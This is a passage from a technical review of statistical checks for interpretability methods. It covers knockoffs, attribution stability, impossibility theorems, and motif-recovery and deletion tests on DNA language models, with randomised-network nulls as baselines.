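Knockoffs test many features together. Each feature gets an artificial copy, constructed without looking at the outcome, such that swapping any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The analyst fits a model to the originals and the copies, then subtracts each copy's importance from its original's to get a difference $W_j$. For a feature with no additional information about the outcome, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates the number of large positive ones that arose by chance. The analyst selects features with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest threshold $t$ for which

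$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

If 40 features are above the threshold and three are below its negative, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, which meets a target false discovery rate of 10%. As in the Monte Carlo formula, the added one limits the resolution, so at a 10% target the method cannot select fewer than ten features. Knockoffs are better suited to finding informative features during training than to examining an existing network, because the model must take both the originals and the copies as inputs.

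### Testing stability instead of chance

Some attribution tests use p-values without comparing the scores with chance. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) describes MeTFA, which tests whether an attribution score stays high when a little noise is added to the input. MeTFA makes $N$ noisy copies of the input, computes an attribution map for each, and counts how often a feature's score reaches a threshold $h$. If the median score is no higher than $h$, each copy has at most about a 50% chance of reaching it, so the count can be compared with the number of heads in $N$ fair coin tosses. For example, if a pixel reaches the threshold in 16 of 20 copies, the p-value is 0.006.

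This calculation is exact even for small $N$ and does not assume that the scores are normally distributed. The median also limits the influence of a few extreme maps. MeTFA can provide a confidence interval for the median, and it averages the scores within that interval to produce a smoother map.

However, a stable attribution may still be no better than chance. A method that always highlights the centre of an image would get very small p-values in MeTFA, because noise does not move the centre. The same would be true of the GC-only classifier whenever the noise leaves GC content almost unchanged. Conversely, a noisy method can find motifs more often than chance across thousands of windows even if each map is unstable. MeTFA helps researchers decide whether to trust the details of one map, but it does not replace a matched null.

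### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular attribution methods cannot reliably reveal how a model behaves near an input. The results cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

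The one-variable example from the first section shows why these properties cause trouble. Its function is flat at $x = 2$, but with a reference of 0, every complete method must give the only variable a score of $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. Any other function that starts at 0 and passes through 1 at $x = 2$ gets the same score, whether it is rising or falling there. We therefore cannot tell from the score whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

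Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any behaviour near the input as one feature varies, and any score for that feature, there is a model with exactly that behaviour and score. The proof requires that the reference inputs include some values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models be flexible enough to behave differently there, as ordinary neural networks are.

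It follows that a user who sees only the attribution cannot distinguish two kinds of local behaviour better than by guessing. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out. For any rule based only on the scores, the theorem gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where both are worst cases over all the models allowed. A coin toss achieves equality.

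Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For random models of the form $ax^n - x$, with a suitable reference, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attributions predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and how well they identify features to which the output is sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did well on images.

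### From a significant attribution to a claim about the model

A significant attribution can still be meaningful despite the theorems. Han and Kim's CTCF maps cover the motif far more than position alone predicts. This is a statistical association between maps and motifs over many windows, while the theorems concern what one map implies about the model's response to changes in one input. The theorems also assume that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proofs extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but each number that encodes a DNA letter is either 0 or 1.

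Even so, the association alone does not show that changing the motif would change the prediction. An integrated-gradients score, for example, partly reflects inputs that are not valid DNA. An analyst making a claim about a mutation's effect should mutate the sequence and run the model on it.

Bilodeau and colleagues reach the same conclusion and prove that direct queries can work. Suppose the output changes no faster than the feature, and the analyst wants to detect a change of 1% in the output when one feature varies by up to 5%. Their formula gives a sensitivity of

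$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n,$$

with no false positives, which is 92% after $n = 5$ evaluations at random values of the feature. The cost rises steeply when features vary together, and they estimate about 20,000 evaluations for ten features. In-silico mutagenesis is a direct query of this kind for single letters, but it can miss effects that appear only when several letters change.

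When testing every input directly would take too long, the analyst can test a sample and measure how well attributions predict the results. Li and colleagues did this with 500 sets of attention heads for each letter order. A set's total attribution correlated with the effect of removing it at 0.84 to 0.92. They caution that this does not limit the error for any individual set, but it does give a reason to trust the attributions as a guide for that model and task. A p-value against a null of shuffled inputs would not give such a reason.

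## Motif recovery and deletion tests in transcription-factor models

Researchers usually check attributions in DNA models by measuring how much of a known motif the highest-scoring stretch covers, or by deleting the highest-scoring letters and measuring how far the prediction falls. Zhou and colleagues applied both tests to five transcription factors in their ICML 2026 position paper and concluded that attributions often fail them. In September 2026, Han and Kim reanalysed the same five factors and argued that the tests caused much of the failure. Their preprint contains several inconsistencies, but readers can resolve most of them using the numbers it reports.

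### The audit of five factors

Zhou and colleagues surveyed the 3,575 papers described in the first section and found that 86% used only one interpretability method, and 2.81% checked the results with laboratory experiments. The language model's labels matched hand checks of a sample 98% of the time. A survey of reporting practices can't show how often attributions are wrong, so they then ran their own audit.

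Zhou and colleagues chose the five factors as stress tests. They expected CTCF and MAX to be easy because they regarded those motifs as long and distinctive. They used SP1 for GC-rich DNA and TBP for AT-rich DNA to test whether methods confuse a motif with background composition. They chose GATA1 to test spatial precision because its motif is only about six letters long.

The positive examples were ChIP-seq peaks from ENCODE, a public catalogue of functional DNA. The negatives were regions outside the peaks, matched on length and chromosome but not on GC content. The motif positions came from UniBind, a database of experimentally supported binding sites.

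Zhou and colleagues used three DNA language models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). Such models first learn to predict letters in unlabelled genomes and are then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a specific task, here separating bound from unbound windows. Most of the models did this well, but DNABERT-2 reached an accuracy of only 0.587 on MAX, so its MAX attributions provide little evidence about attribution methods.

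The audit covered five methods: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in-silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of an input. The categorical Jacobian measures how much changing one position alters the model's predicted letters at the others.

On NTv3, median motif coverage was above 0.5 for CTCF and mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, although the categorical Jacobian's median for GATA1 was close to zero. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all windows scored close to zero with every method. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that background composition had confounded the explanations. In their guidelines, they ask researchers to compare attributions with random scores and shuffled sequences, but their own coverage results include neither comparison, as Han and Kim point out.

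### Deriving the chance overlap

The first section gave the chance coverage for CTCF as 0.0385, and the general formula takes only a few steps to derive. Let the motif have $L$ letters and the window $N$ letters, and let the frame land on each of its $N-L+1$ possible starts equally often. A frame that starts $d$ letters before or after the motif's start covers $L-d$ of its letters, as long as $d$ is less than $L$. The total over all possible starts is

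$$L + 2\sum_{d=1}^{L-1}(L-d) = L + L(L-1) = L^2.$$

Dividing by $L$ converts letters into fractions of the motif, and dividing by the number of starts gives the average:

$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N-L+1}.$$

For CTCF, $L = 19$ and $N = 512$, so $\pi_0 = 19/494 = 0.0385$. The formula assumes that the motif isn't close to either end of the window. If CTCF motifs could lie anywhere, edge effects would lower the average by about 1%.

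Han and Kim applied the formula to 268 factors in UniBind. The factors' motifs range from 6 to 21 letters, so in a 512-letter window the coverage expected by chance ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0427. A coverage of 0.04 is more than three times chance for the shortest motif and slightly below chance for the longest.

To put factors on a common scale, they use a chance-corrected score,

$$\frac{s-\pi}{1-\pi},$$

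where $s$ is the measured coverage and $\pi$ is the chance value. The score is zero at chance and one for perfect coverage. For $\pi$ they use the positional null, which is 0.0697 for CTCF, so the measured coverage of 0.586 gives

$$\frac{0.586-0.0697}{1-0.0697} = 0.555.$$

### The reanalysis

Han and Kim fine-tuned HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 for each factor and computed integrated gradients. They matched negatives to positives on GC content, using histogram bins two percentage points wide, and repeated the training with different random seeds.

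| Factor | Motif length | Coverage | Uniform chance | Positional null | Corrected score | Corrected score across repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.586 | 0.0385 | 0.0697 | 0.555 | 0.503 to 0.678 (5 runs) |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.502 | 0.0219 | 0.0443 | 0.479 | 0.271 to 0.491 (5 runs) |
| MAX | 10 | 0.339 | 0.0199 | 0.0364 | 0.314 | 0.276 to 0.326 (3 runs) |
| TBP | 15 | 0.013 | 0.0301 | 0.0531 | −0.042 | −0.022 to 0.006 (3 runs) |
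| SP1 | 15 | 0.009 | 0.0301 | 0.0478 | −0.041 | −0.022 to 0.001 (3 runs) |

They don't interpret the negative scores as evidence that attributions avoid the motif, which seems right for SP1. The average coverage of randomly placed frames over SP1's 65 annotated held-out windows has a standard error of about 0.017, so an average coverage of 0.009 is only 1.2 standard errors below uniform chance.

Han and Kim conclude that the audit's three categories do not hold after correction for chance. They describe those categories as good motif recovery for CTCF and MAX, degraded recovery for GATA1, and almost none for SP1 and TBP. In their own results, GATA1 ranks second, above MAX, and the only clear division separates three factors whose motifs the attributions recover from two whose motifs they do not.

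### Does the correction cause the change?

GATA1 already ranks second on uncorrected coverage, and the correction lowers every factor's score by 0.02 to 0.06, so the correction did not cause GATA1's change in rank. The ranking differs from the audit's because Han and Kim used their own fine-tuned models and GC-matched negatives.

Han and Kim also corrected the audit's own values, which they read from a plot, by dividing them by uniform chance. This gave 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX, 13.3 for GATA1, 1.4 for SP1 and 1.5 for TBP. They treat this only as a consistency check, but say it makes GATA1 indistinguishable from the two easy factors.

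The ratios are misleading because the maximum ratio depends on motif length. Perfect coverage is 26 times chance for CTCF and 50 times for MAX. Multiplying the ratios by the chance values gives coverages of about 0.59 for CTCF, 0.31 for MAX and 0.29 for GATA1. The corrected scores against uniform chance are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.28. In the audit's data, MAX therefore scores about the same as GATA1 on Han and Kim's scale, and well below CTCF.

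Zhou and colleagues also grouped GATA1 with MAX in their results section, where they reported lower medians for both. They paired MAX with CTCF only in the experimental design. The audit's results had therefore already contradicted part of the classification that the reanalysis overturns.

The audit's design has a problem. GATA1 was chosen for its short motif and MAX was among the factors chosen for long motifs, but Han and Kim found that every annotated GATA1 motif in the audit's data is 11 letters long, while the MAX motif is 10.

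Zhou and colleagues report medians, which are hard to compare with the average that the chance formula gives. A randomly placed frame misses the CTCF motif completely in 92.5% of windows, so the median coverage under chance is zero. Han and Kim found that coverage in each window tends to be close to either zero or one. If the share of successful windows rises from 49% to 51%, the median can therefore jump from near zero to near one while the average barely changes. Reporting the average and the share of windows with coverage above 0.5 avoids this problem.

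### Inconsistencies in the preprint

Han and Kim give two positional values for CTCF. The text and main results use 0.0697, while a table of chance levels lists 0.0888 under the heading "centre-biased null". The larger value would lower CTCF's corrected score from 0.555 to 0.546. Using that table's values for all five factors leaves the same three above chance, in the same order, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

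Han and Kim also give conflicting accounts of where the coverage values come from. The caption of the results table attributes them to their own models, but another caption and the limitations section describe them as corrections of numbers from the audit's plot. The first account is almost certainly right, because identical values appear in a second table of results from their own models, and GATA1's coverage of 0.502 is far from the 0.29 implied by the ratios. The other statements may be left over from an earlier draft.

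The remaining conflicts are minor. In one passage, six of the 268 factors had too few positives for GC matching, while in another, six failed to fill the histogram. According to the abstract, the chance levels have bootstrap intervals, but the uniform chance level is exact once the motif and window lengths are fixed, as stated in the main text.

### Which conclusions survive

The separation of CTCF, GATA1 and MAX from SP1 and TBP is well supported. Every repeated run for the first three factors scored at least 0.271, and none for SP1 or TBP scored above 0.006. Zhou and colleagues found the same separation on NTv3 without GC-matched negatives, except with the categorical Jacobian, whose median coverage was near zero for GATA1 as well as for SP1 and TBP.

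CTCF's lead over GATA1 also holds up within the reanalysis, because CTCF's lowest run (0.503) scored above GATA1's highest (0.491). GATA1's lead over MAX is much less secure. GATA1's first three runs were within 0.009 of each other, but the next two scored much lower, at 0.316 and 0.271. Of the 56 possible ways to reassign the eight GATA1 and MAX runs to the two factors, 7 give GATA1 a lead at least as large as the real one (p = 0.125).

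These runs also show why claims about a training method have to treat the training run as the independent unit. For CTCF, a bootstrap over windows within one run gives an interval of ±0.019, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.066. Validation AUC would not have revealed this variation, since it stayed within 0.004 across the GATA1 runs. Han and Kim therefore make no claim about the order of the three recovered factors where their results differ from the audit's.

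### Why the SP1 and TBP maps miss the motif

An attribution map can miss a motif either because the method failed to show what the model uses or because the model doesn't use the motif. Zhou and colleagues count the SP1 and TBP results as failures of the explanations. Han and Kim argue instead that the models can solve these two tasks mostly from sequence composition, so an accurate attribution map would not show a motif.

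Han and Kim propose running a composition screen before computing any attributions, to test whether the task requires sequence order. The analyst makes pair-preserving shuffles of the positive sequences and runs the trained classifier on them. If the shuffles score as high as the originals, the task doesn't require sequence order. Han and Kim report how far the shuffled positives score above the real negatives. They also compare each full model with the best of several k-mer probes, which are simple classifiers that only count short words of $k$ letters. A small gap means word counts are nearly enough for the task.

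| Factor | Shuffled positives minus negatives | Full model's AUC minus best k-mer probe's | Score on real positives | Score on uniformly random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.238 | 0.319 | 0.797 | 0.303 |
| GATA1 | 0.420 | 0.240 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| MAX | 0.694 | 0.202 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| TBP | 0.724 | 0.095 | 0.745 | 0.983 |
| SP1 | 0.635 | 0.094 | 0.917 | 0.946 |

TBP comes closest to failing the screen. A predicted probability can't be negative, so TBP's shuffled positives must average at least 0.724, while the real ones average 0.745. The k-mer gaps also fit Han and Kim's explanation, because the attributions miss the motifs of the two factors with the smallest gaps. The full models' accuracy didn't reveal these misses, since their AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.98 on all five factors.

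MAX is harder to explain because the attributions recover its motif in many windows, even though its shuffled positives score further above the negatives than SP1's do and its model scores random letters almost as high as real positives. A high score on shuffled or random DNA therefore shows that the model can make its prediction without the motif, but the model may still use the motif when it is present. A small k-mer gap also does not prove that SP1's motif is unnecessary, because a probe that counts six-letter words can count GGGCGG itself.

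Random letters may score so highly because they contain many CG pairs. A sequence of 512 uniformly random letters contains about 32, compared with about five in a typical human window of the same length. Many promoters are also rich in CG pairs, so a model that learned to recognise promoters by counting CG pairs would give random letters a high score.

GC matching would not remove this shortcut, because GC content alone separates Han and Kim's positives from their negatives with an AUC of only 0.522 to 0.569. Their conclusion that background composition doesn't separate the classes is too broad, since it rests on GC content alone. Comparing dinucleotide frequencies as well would show whether the negatives need better matching.

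Han and Kim also found that SP1 and TBP are a poor contrast, because the positive windows for the two factors average 58.0% and 58.2% GC. The TATA box that TBP binds is rich in A and T, but the promoters around it are not, so the audit's 512-base windows had nearly the same average composition for both factors.

### Deletion tests and the fully masked input

A deletion test can show whether a model relies on the letters with high attribution, even when they aren't in an annotated motif. Zhou and colleagues replaced letters in order of decreasing attribution with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. They plotted the prediction against the number of letters replaced and measured the area under the curve. If the attribution is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly, which gives a small area.

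For SP1 and TBP on NTv3, the areas under the deletion curves were close to 1 for every method, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that none reliably identified what drives the predictions. But if the area covers the whole curve, a value near 1 means that the prediction stayed high even after most of the window had been deleted. No deletion order could score well on such a model. We need to know the prediction for a fully masked window before we can conclude that the attributions are at fault.

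Han and Kim measured this prediction for their own models. They also used Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation, to compare deletion in order of attribution with deletion in random order. Positive values mean that deleting by attribution lowers the prediction more.

| Factor | Fully masked score | Cohen's $d$, attribution order against random order |
|---|---|---|
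| CTCF | 0.596 | −0.13 |
| GATA1 | 0.060 | 1.39 |
| MAX | 0.032 | 2.32 |
| TBP | 0.187 | 1.19 |
| SP1 | 0.200 | 1.02 |

The CTCF model classifies a window of 512 Ns as bound, scoring it 0.596 against a decision boundary of 0.5. In a sample of 200 sequences, the average prediction starts at 0.676, drops to 0.555 after 32 deletions, rises to 0.763 after 96 and 0.767 after 128, and ends at 0.596. The average prediction is therefore higher with a quarter of the letters deleted than with the sequence intact. The area under this curve doesn't measure faithfulness, because the model responds to the Ns themselves.

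The SP1 and TBP results support Han and Kim's explanation. Deleting letters by attribution lowers the prediction about one standard deviation more than deleting them at random, so the maps identify something the models use, even though it is rarely the annotated motif. For CTCF, the maps usually highlight the motif, but deletion suggests they are no better than random. Motif coverage and deletion can give opposite results for the same maps, so one test cannot replace the other.

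### Matched controls for deletion

Random-order deletion is the most common control because it shows how much the prediction changes when letters are deleted at random. It matches the number of deletions but not the clustering of high-scoring letters. In a 512-letter window, 32 scattered Ns interrupt about 163 of the 507 overlapping six-letter words, while a single run of 32 Ns interrupts only 37.

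This may help explain an odd result for CTCF. The prediction was 0.401 after 32 random deletions, but 0.555 after deleting the letters with the highest attribution. A fairer control would delete runs of the same lengths at random places in the window.

A second control deletes an equally long region elsewhere in the same sequence, which keeps both the size and the contiguity of the deletion. A third replaces letters with others of the same composition instead of Ns, so GC content stays the same and the input looks more natural. Han and Kim combined the two in a motif ablation:

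1. Record the prediction for the original sequence.
2. Replace the motif with letters of matching composition and record the prediction.
3. Do the same to an unrelated region of the same length.
4. Subtract the prediction in step 2 from the one in step 3 to get the drop specific to the motif.

Suppose a model predicts 0.90 for the intact sequence, 0.55 with the motif deleted, and 0.85 with a control region of the same length deleted. Deleting the motif lowers the prediction by 0.35. Of this, 0.05 comes from disturbing any region of that length, so the motif-specific drop is 0.30.

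A single replacement can give a misleading result. If the analyst shuffles the letters of GGGCGG at random, the result is GGGCGG again one time in six. The unrelated region might also contain a partner's motif. Averaging over several replacements and several regions reduces both problems. A small drop still does not prove that the model does not use the motif, because many promoters contain more than one SP1 site and the remaining copies may keep the prediction high. Replacing all the copies together tests for this.

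### Deletion and tokenisation

DNABERT-2 reads DNA in tokens of several letters each, formed by merging strings that often occur together. Masking a letter with N breaks up the token that contains it. Han and Kim measured this on 20 random 512-letter sequences, which averaged 111.5 tokens before masking. The average rose to 142.3 tokens with 20 letters masked, 186.2 with 50, 253.1 with 100, and 445.9 with 300. HyenaDNA reads single letters, so its count stayed at 513 throughout.

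A deletion curve for HyenaDNA therefore measures its response to missing letters, while one for DNABERT-2 also measures its response to a longer, more fragmented input. This makes curves from the two models hard to compare. Han and Kim note that the audit's methods separate after 20 to 50 deletions, when DNABERT-2's input has already grown by 28% to 67%. However, Zhou and colleagues reported this separation for NTv3, so DNABERT-2's tokens can't account for it.

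The extra tokens also affect comparisons within DNABERT-2, because scattered Ns break up more tokens than a contiguous run does. Deleting bases in random order will usually fragment the input more than deleting them by attribution, which gives the random control an artificial advantage.

In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) use a good method to compare DNABERT-2 with a convolutional network, which reads single letters. They altered whole tokens in DNABERT-2 and single letters in the convolutional network, but changed the same number of letters in both models in each round. As a check, they also altered the least important parts first, which should barely affect the prediction.

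Kurth and colleagues replaced parts of the sequence with unknown symbols, random letters or complements, which swap A with T and C with G. They caution that random letters may reintroduce patterns by chance. Complements are a useful alternative because they leave GC content unchanged. Replacing the most important parts with unknown symbols or complements generally lowered DNABERT-2's predictions more than the convolutional network's.

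Kurth and colleagues' comparison with known motifs has weaker controls. Every recurring pattern they extracted from DNABERT-2's attributions matched a motif in a database, including GC-rich patterns for human promoters. But the promoters were 62% GC and the negatives 48%, so if letters occur independently, GGGCGG is 4.6 times as common by chance in the promoters as in the negatives. Kurth and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be separating the classes by their GC-rich regions. Repeating the motif search on shuffled or GC-matched inputs would show how many matches to expect from composition alone.

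### AT content and motif position

DNA language models may be biased toward certain nucleotide compositions before fine-tuning. Cheng and Zhang (2026) examined this in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, using promoters from the bacterium *E. coli*. These promoters contain two short patterns, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 letters apart. If a mutation weakens TATAAT, an AT-rich stretch called an UP element can compensate, but only upstream of TTGACA.

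Cheng and Zhang measured each model's log-likelihood, which is higher for sequences the model assigns a higher probability. The main comparison used 100 promoters with a weakened TATAAT and 100 that also had an UP element and a second compensating pattern. HyenaDNA assigned the compensated version a higher log-likelihood 63% of the time, the only significant result among five models after correction for multiple tests.

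Cheng and Zhang's control sequences had the same nucleotide composition as the compensated promoters, but with the UP element moved downstream of TTGACA, where it doesn't work. The models preferred the correct version only 40% to 52% of the time, so there was no evidence that any of them detected the right position. A simple scoring rule with about 100 parameters, which checks for each element at its expected place, chose correctly 98% of the time. Cheng and Zhang wrote the correct positions into this rule, but a version that used only the relative order and spacing of the elements still scored 92%.

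Cheng and Zhang then varied the AT content of the background from 30% to 80%. AT content and log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 in the three models tested. They conclude that the models treat AT-rich DNA as more promoter-like. Much of this correlation probably arises because any sequence dominated by two letters is easier to predict. A model that only adjusted to each sequence's letter frequencies would gain about 17 units of log-likelihood between 50% and 80% AT, compared with about 23 for HyenaDNA on promoters with both patterns intact.

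The paper's headline claim is that composition matters 46 times as much as position. This figure, from HyenaDNA alone, is the ratio of the 21-unit effect of raising AT content from 30% to 80% to the 0.46-unit effect of moving one nine-letter element. A fairer comparison, between the effects of the UP element's presence and its position, gives a ratio of eight. That ratio is also very uncertain, because with 30 sequences per condition, the standard error of the 0.46-unit difference is about 1.0. The true effect of position could be zero or several times larger than measured.

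The choice of organism is another limitation. HyenaDNA was pretrained on the human genome, so it had no bacterial promoters to learn from. Evo2-1B is a fairer test because its training data included diverse genomes, and it preferred the correct position only 46% of the time. These results also concern only pretrained likelihoods. Han and Kim's CTCF results show that a fine-tuned model can still learn a specific motif when composition isn't enough to solve the task.

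Some larger models are more sensitive to the order of elements. Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, moved one part of a synthetic gene construct at a time, such as its promoter or stop codon, so that the construct kept all its parts but could no longer produce the protein. They tested whether 12 models gave the broken versions lower likelihoods. Nine models detected fewer than half of the types of rearrangement on at least one dataset, while Evo2-7B and GENERanno-0.5B did well throughout. The criterion was lenient, because a rearrangement counted as detected if the average likelihood fell significantly, and with 1,500 constructs per dataset a drop of about one twentieth of a standard deviation would be enough.

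## Comparing trained models with randomised ones

Baselines that use shuffled or matched inputs change the input but not the network. They can show that a result depends on letter order, but not that the network learned to use that order. An untrained network also responds to its input, and its activity can reflect structure already in the data. Measuring what training contributed therefore requires comparing the trained network with a randomised copy.

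### Structure that survives random weights

Random weights scramble an input less than one might expect. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where each column of $D$ is the direction of one underlying feature and $z$ has only a few non-zero entries. An untrained linear layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$, which gives

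$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.$$

The output combines the same few features, in the same amounts, along new directions. A method that searches for such features can find them even though the layer has learned nothing. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations a random two-layer network seemed to preserve this structure and perhaps even sharpen it.

The same problem arises with DNA. A GC-rich patch gives an untrained network different inputs from the surrounding letters, so its attribution map can differ there too. Whether the patch scores high or low depends on the random weights, so averaging the maps of many random networks cancels these differences and makes the null look flat. It is better to compute the test statistic separately for each random network and compare the trained network's statistic with the whole distribution.

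### What each kind of randomisation removes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build a randomised comparison. Some apply to parts of a language model, which turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a series of blocks.

| Null | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Everything learned | Architecture, inputs, interpretability method |
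| Blocks redrawn, embeddings kept | What the blocks learned | The learned vector for each token |
| One block reinitialised | What that block learned | The other blocks |
| Activations rotated | Alignment with individual units | Distances and angles between activation vectors |
| Training labels shuffled, network retrained | The link between inputs and labels | Architecture, training procedure, input statistics |
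| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned later | What it had learned by then |

Heap and colleagues compared trained models with two versions in which all the weights were randomised. One used the models' original starting weights, and the other used random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The matched weights gave results closer to those of the trained models, which makes them the stricter null. This may be because training changes the scale of the weights.

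Rotation multiplies every activation vector by the same random orthogonal matrix $Q$. It suits claims about single units, for example that one unit responds to CTCF motifs. It is useless for testing a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the network's internal activity. If a probe with weights $w$ gives the vector $h$ a score of $w^\top h$, a probe with weights $Qw$ gives the rotated vector the same score:

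$$(Qw)^\top (Qh) = w^\top Q^\top Q h = w^\top h.$$

Retraining on shuffled labels takes a lot of compute, because every null draw requires a full training run. Shuffling only the labels that a probe learns from takes very little compute, but it instead tests whether the activations predict the label at all. An untrained network's activations may also predict it.

For a DNA language model, the most useful checkpoint is often the pretrained model before fine-tuning on the protein of interest. Comparing it with the fine-tuned model shows what fine-tuning added. A single checkpoint does not provide a null distribution, so a p-value would require checkpoints from several training runs.

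### Saliency maps and a dead salmon

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) is an early example of this kind of test. As "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" recounts, they found that attribution maps for images can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. If a method gives nearly the same map for the trained and randomised networks, that map is poor evidence of what the trained network learned.

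Passing the test is weaker evidence. A program that ignored the network and drew random noise would pass, because its maps for the trained and randomised networks would differ. Methods that do depend on the weights can also be unreliable. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) constructed inputs that changed the attribution map arbitrarily while leaving the prediction the same. Some resemblance between the two maps also doesn't prove that the trained one is wrong, because a trained network may rely on the same image edges that a random network passes on.

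In a 2009 brain-imaging study, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where activity significantly predicted the photographs' emotional content. They had tested a very large number of places without correcting for multiple comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. The experiment averaged BERT's token vectors over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer, it then correlated the review's sentiment with each principal component (one of the directions in which the vectors vary most). Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the same vectors also predicted sentiment better than chance.

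The correlations and the probe's accuracy have different causes. Testing 20 components at each of 13 layers would give 13 significant correlations on average at the 5% level, even if sentiment were unrelated to all of them. The experiment deliberately omitted the correction for multiple testing, and according to the paper, the correlations would probably disappear with it. The correction would not explain away the probe's accuracy, because random BERT does carry information about sentiment. It turns each word into a fairly consistent vector, and words like "dreadful" predict the label. A probe can therefore read sentiment from a network that doesn't compute it.

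### A test against 100 random networks

The paper's appendix describes a formal version of this comparison, which applies the same method to the trained network and to 100 randomised copies, then computes the Monte Carlo p-value.

| Probing task | Trained model | What the null randomised | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 IMDb sentences | BERT | All weights | No layer significantly better than the null |
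| Part of speech of each word in 500 sentences | BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Blocks only | Final layers significantly better |

Every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing at sentiment by a wide margin, so the conclusion depends entirely on which null is used. It would still be wrong to infer that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew steadily in the later layers. Random networks are also hard to beat on this task, since averaging a sentence's vectors gives a rough summary of its words, which is often enough to classify a film review. The paper suggests comparing such tasks with one that a linear probe can't solve from the tokens alone.

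The part-of-speech result needs the same care, because much of the grammatical information in the other layers is already in the token vectors and remains after they pass through random layers. The test measures how much the trained network adds.

In the geography task, the probe's $R^2$ is the share of variation in the coordinates that it explains. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. This is strong evidence of a modest effect, because a small improvement can be many standard deviations when the random networks vary little. If their standard deviation were 0.004, an improvement of 0.10 would be 25 standard deviations.

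This null kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so some of the 0.45 may also come from training. The null therefore does not measure how much geography the whole model learned.

### When several explanations beat the null

A null can rule out an explanation that a random network would support just as well, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" calls this problem non-identifiability and demonstrates it with a very small system.

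The system copies an input $X$, either 0 or 1, into two units, $A$ and $B$. Its output $Y$ is 1 if either unit is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$. Suppose we want to find the circuit, the set of components responsible for this behaviour. If we switch off $B$ by setting it to 0, the output still equals $X$, so $A$ alone explains the behaviour perfectly. So does $B$ alone, and so do $A$ and $B$ together.

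All three circuits would beat a null in which the units ignored the input. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates only the one containing both $A$ and $B$. Exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the system unchanged, so no simplicity criterion that treats them equally can choose between the other two. More informative interventions can distinguish all three. If $X$ is 0 and we force $A$ to be 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0, so it is eliminated. Forcing $B$ to be 1 eliminates the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both.

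Finding the right intervention is easy here because we know how the system works. In a large network, backup pathways may be active only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) introduced formal tests for circuits. One approach compares a proposed circuit with random circuits. Suppose a set of 20 attention heads preserves 85% of a behaviour, while none of 999 random sets of 20 heads preserves more than 30%. The p-value is 0.001, so the choice of heads clearly matters. But only the proposed set came from a search. Repeating the search on randomised networks would show whether it can find a convincing circuit where none was learned. Neither test would show that the circuit is unique, because a different set of heads might also preserve 85%.

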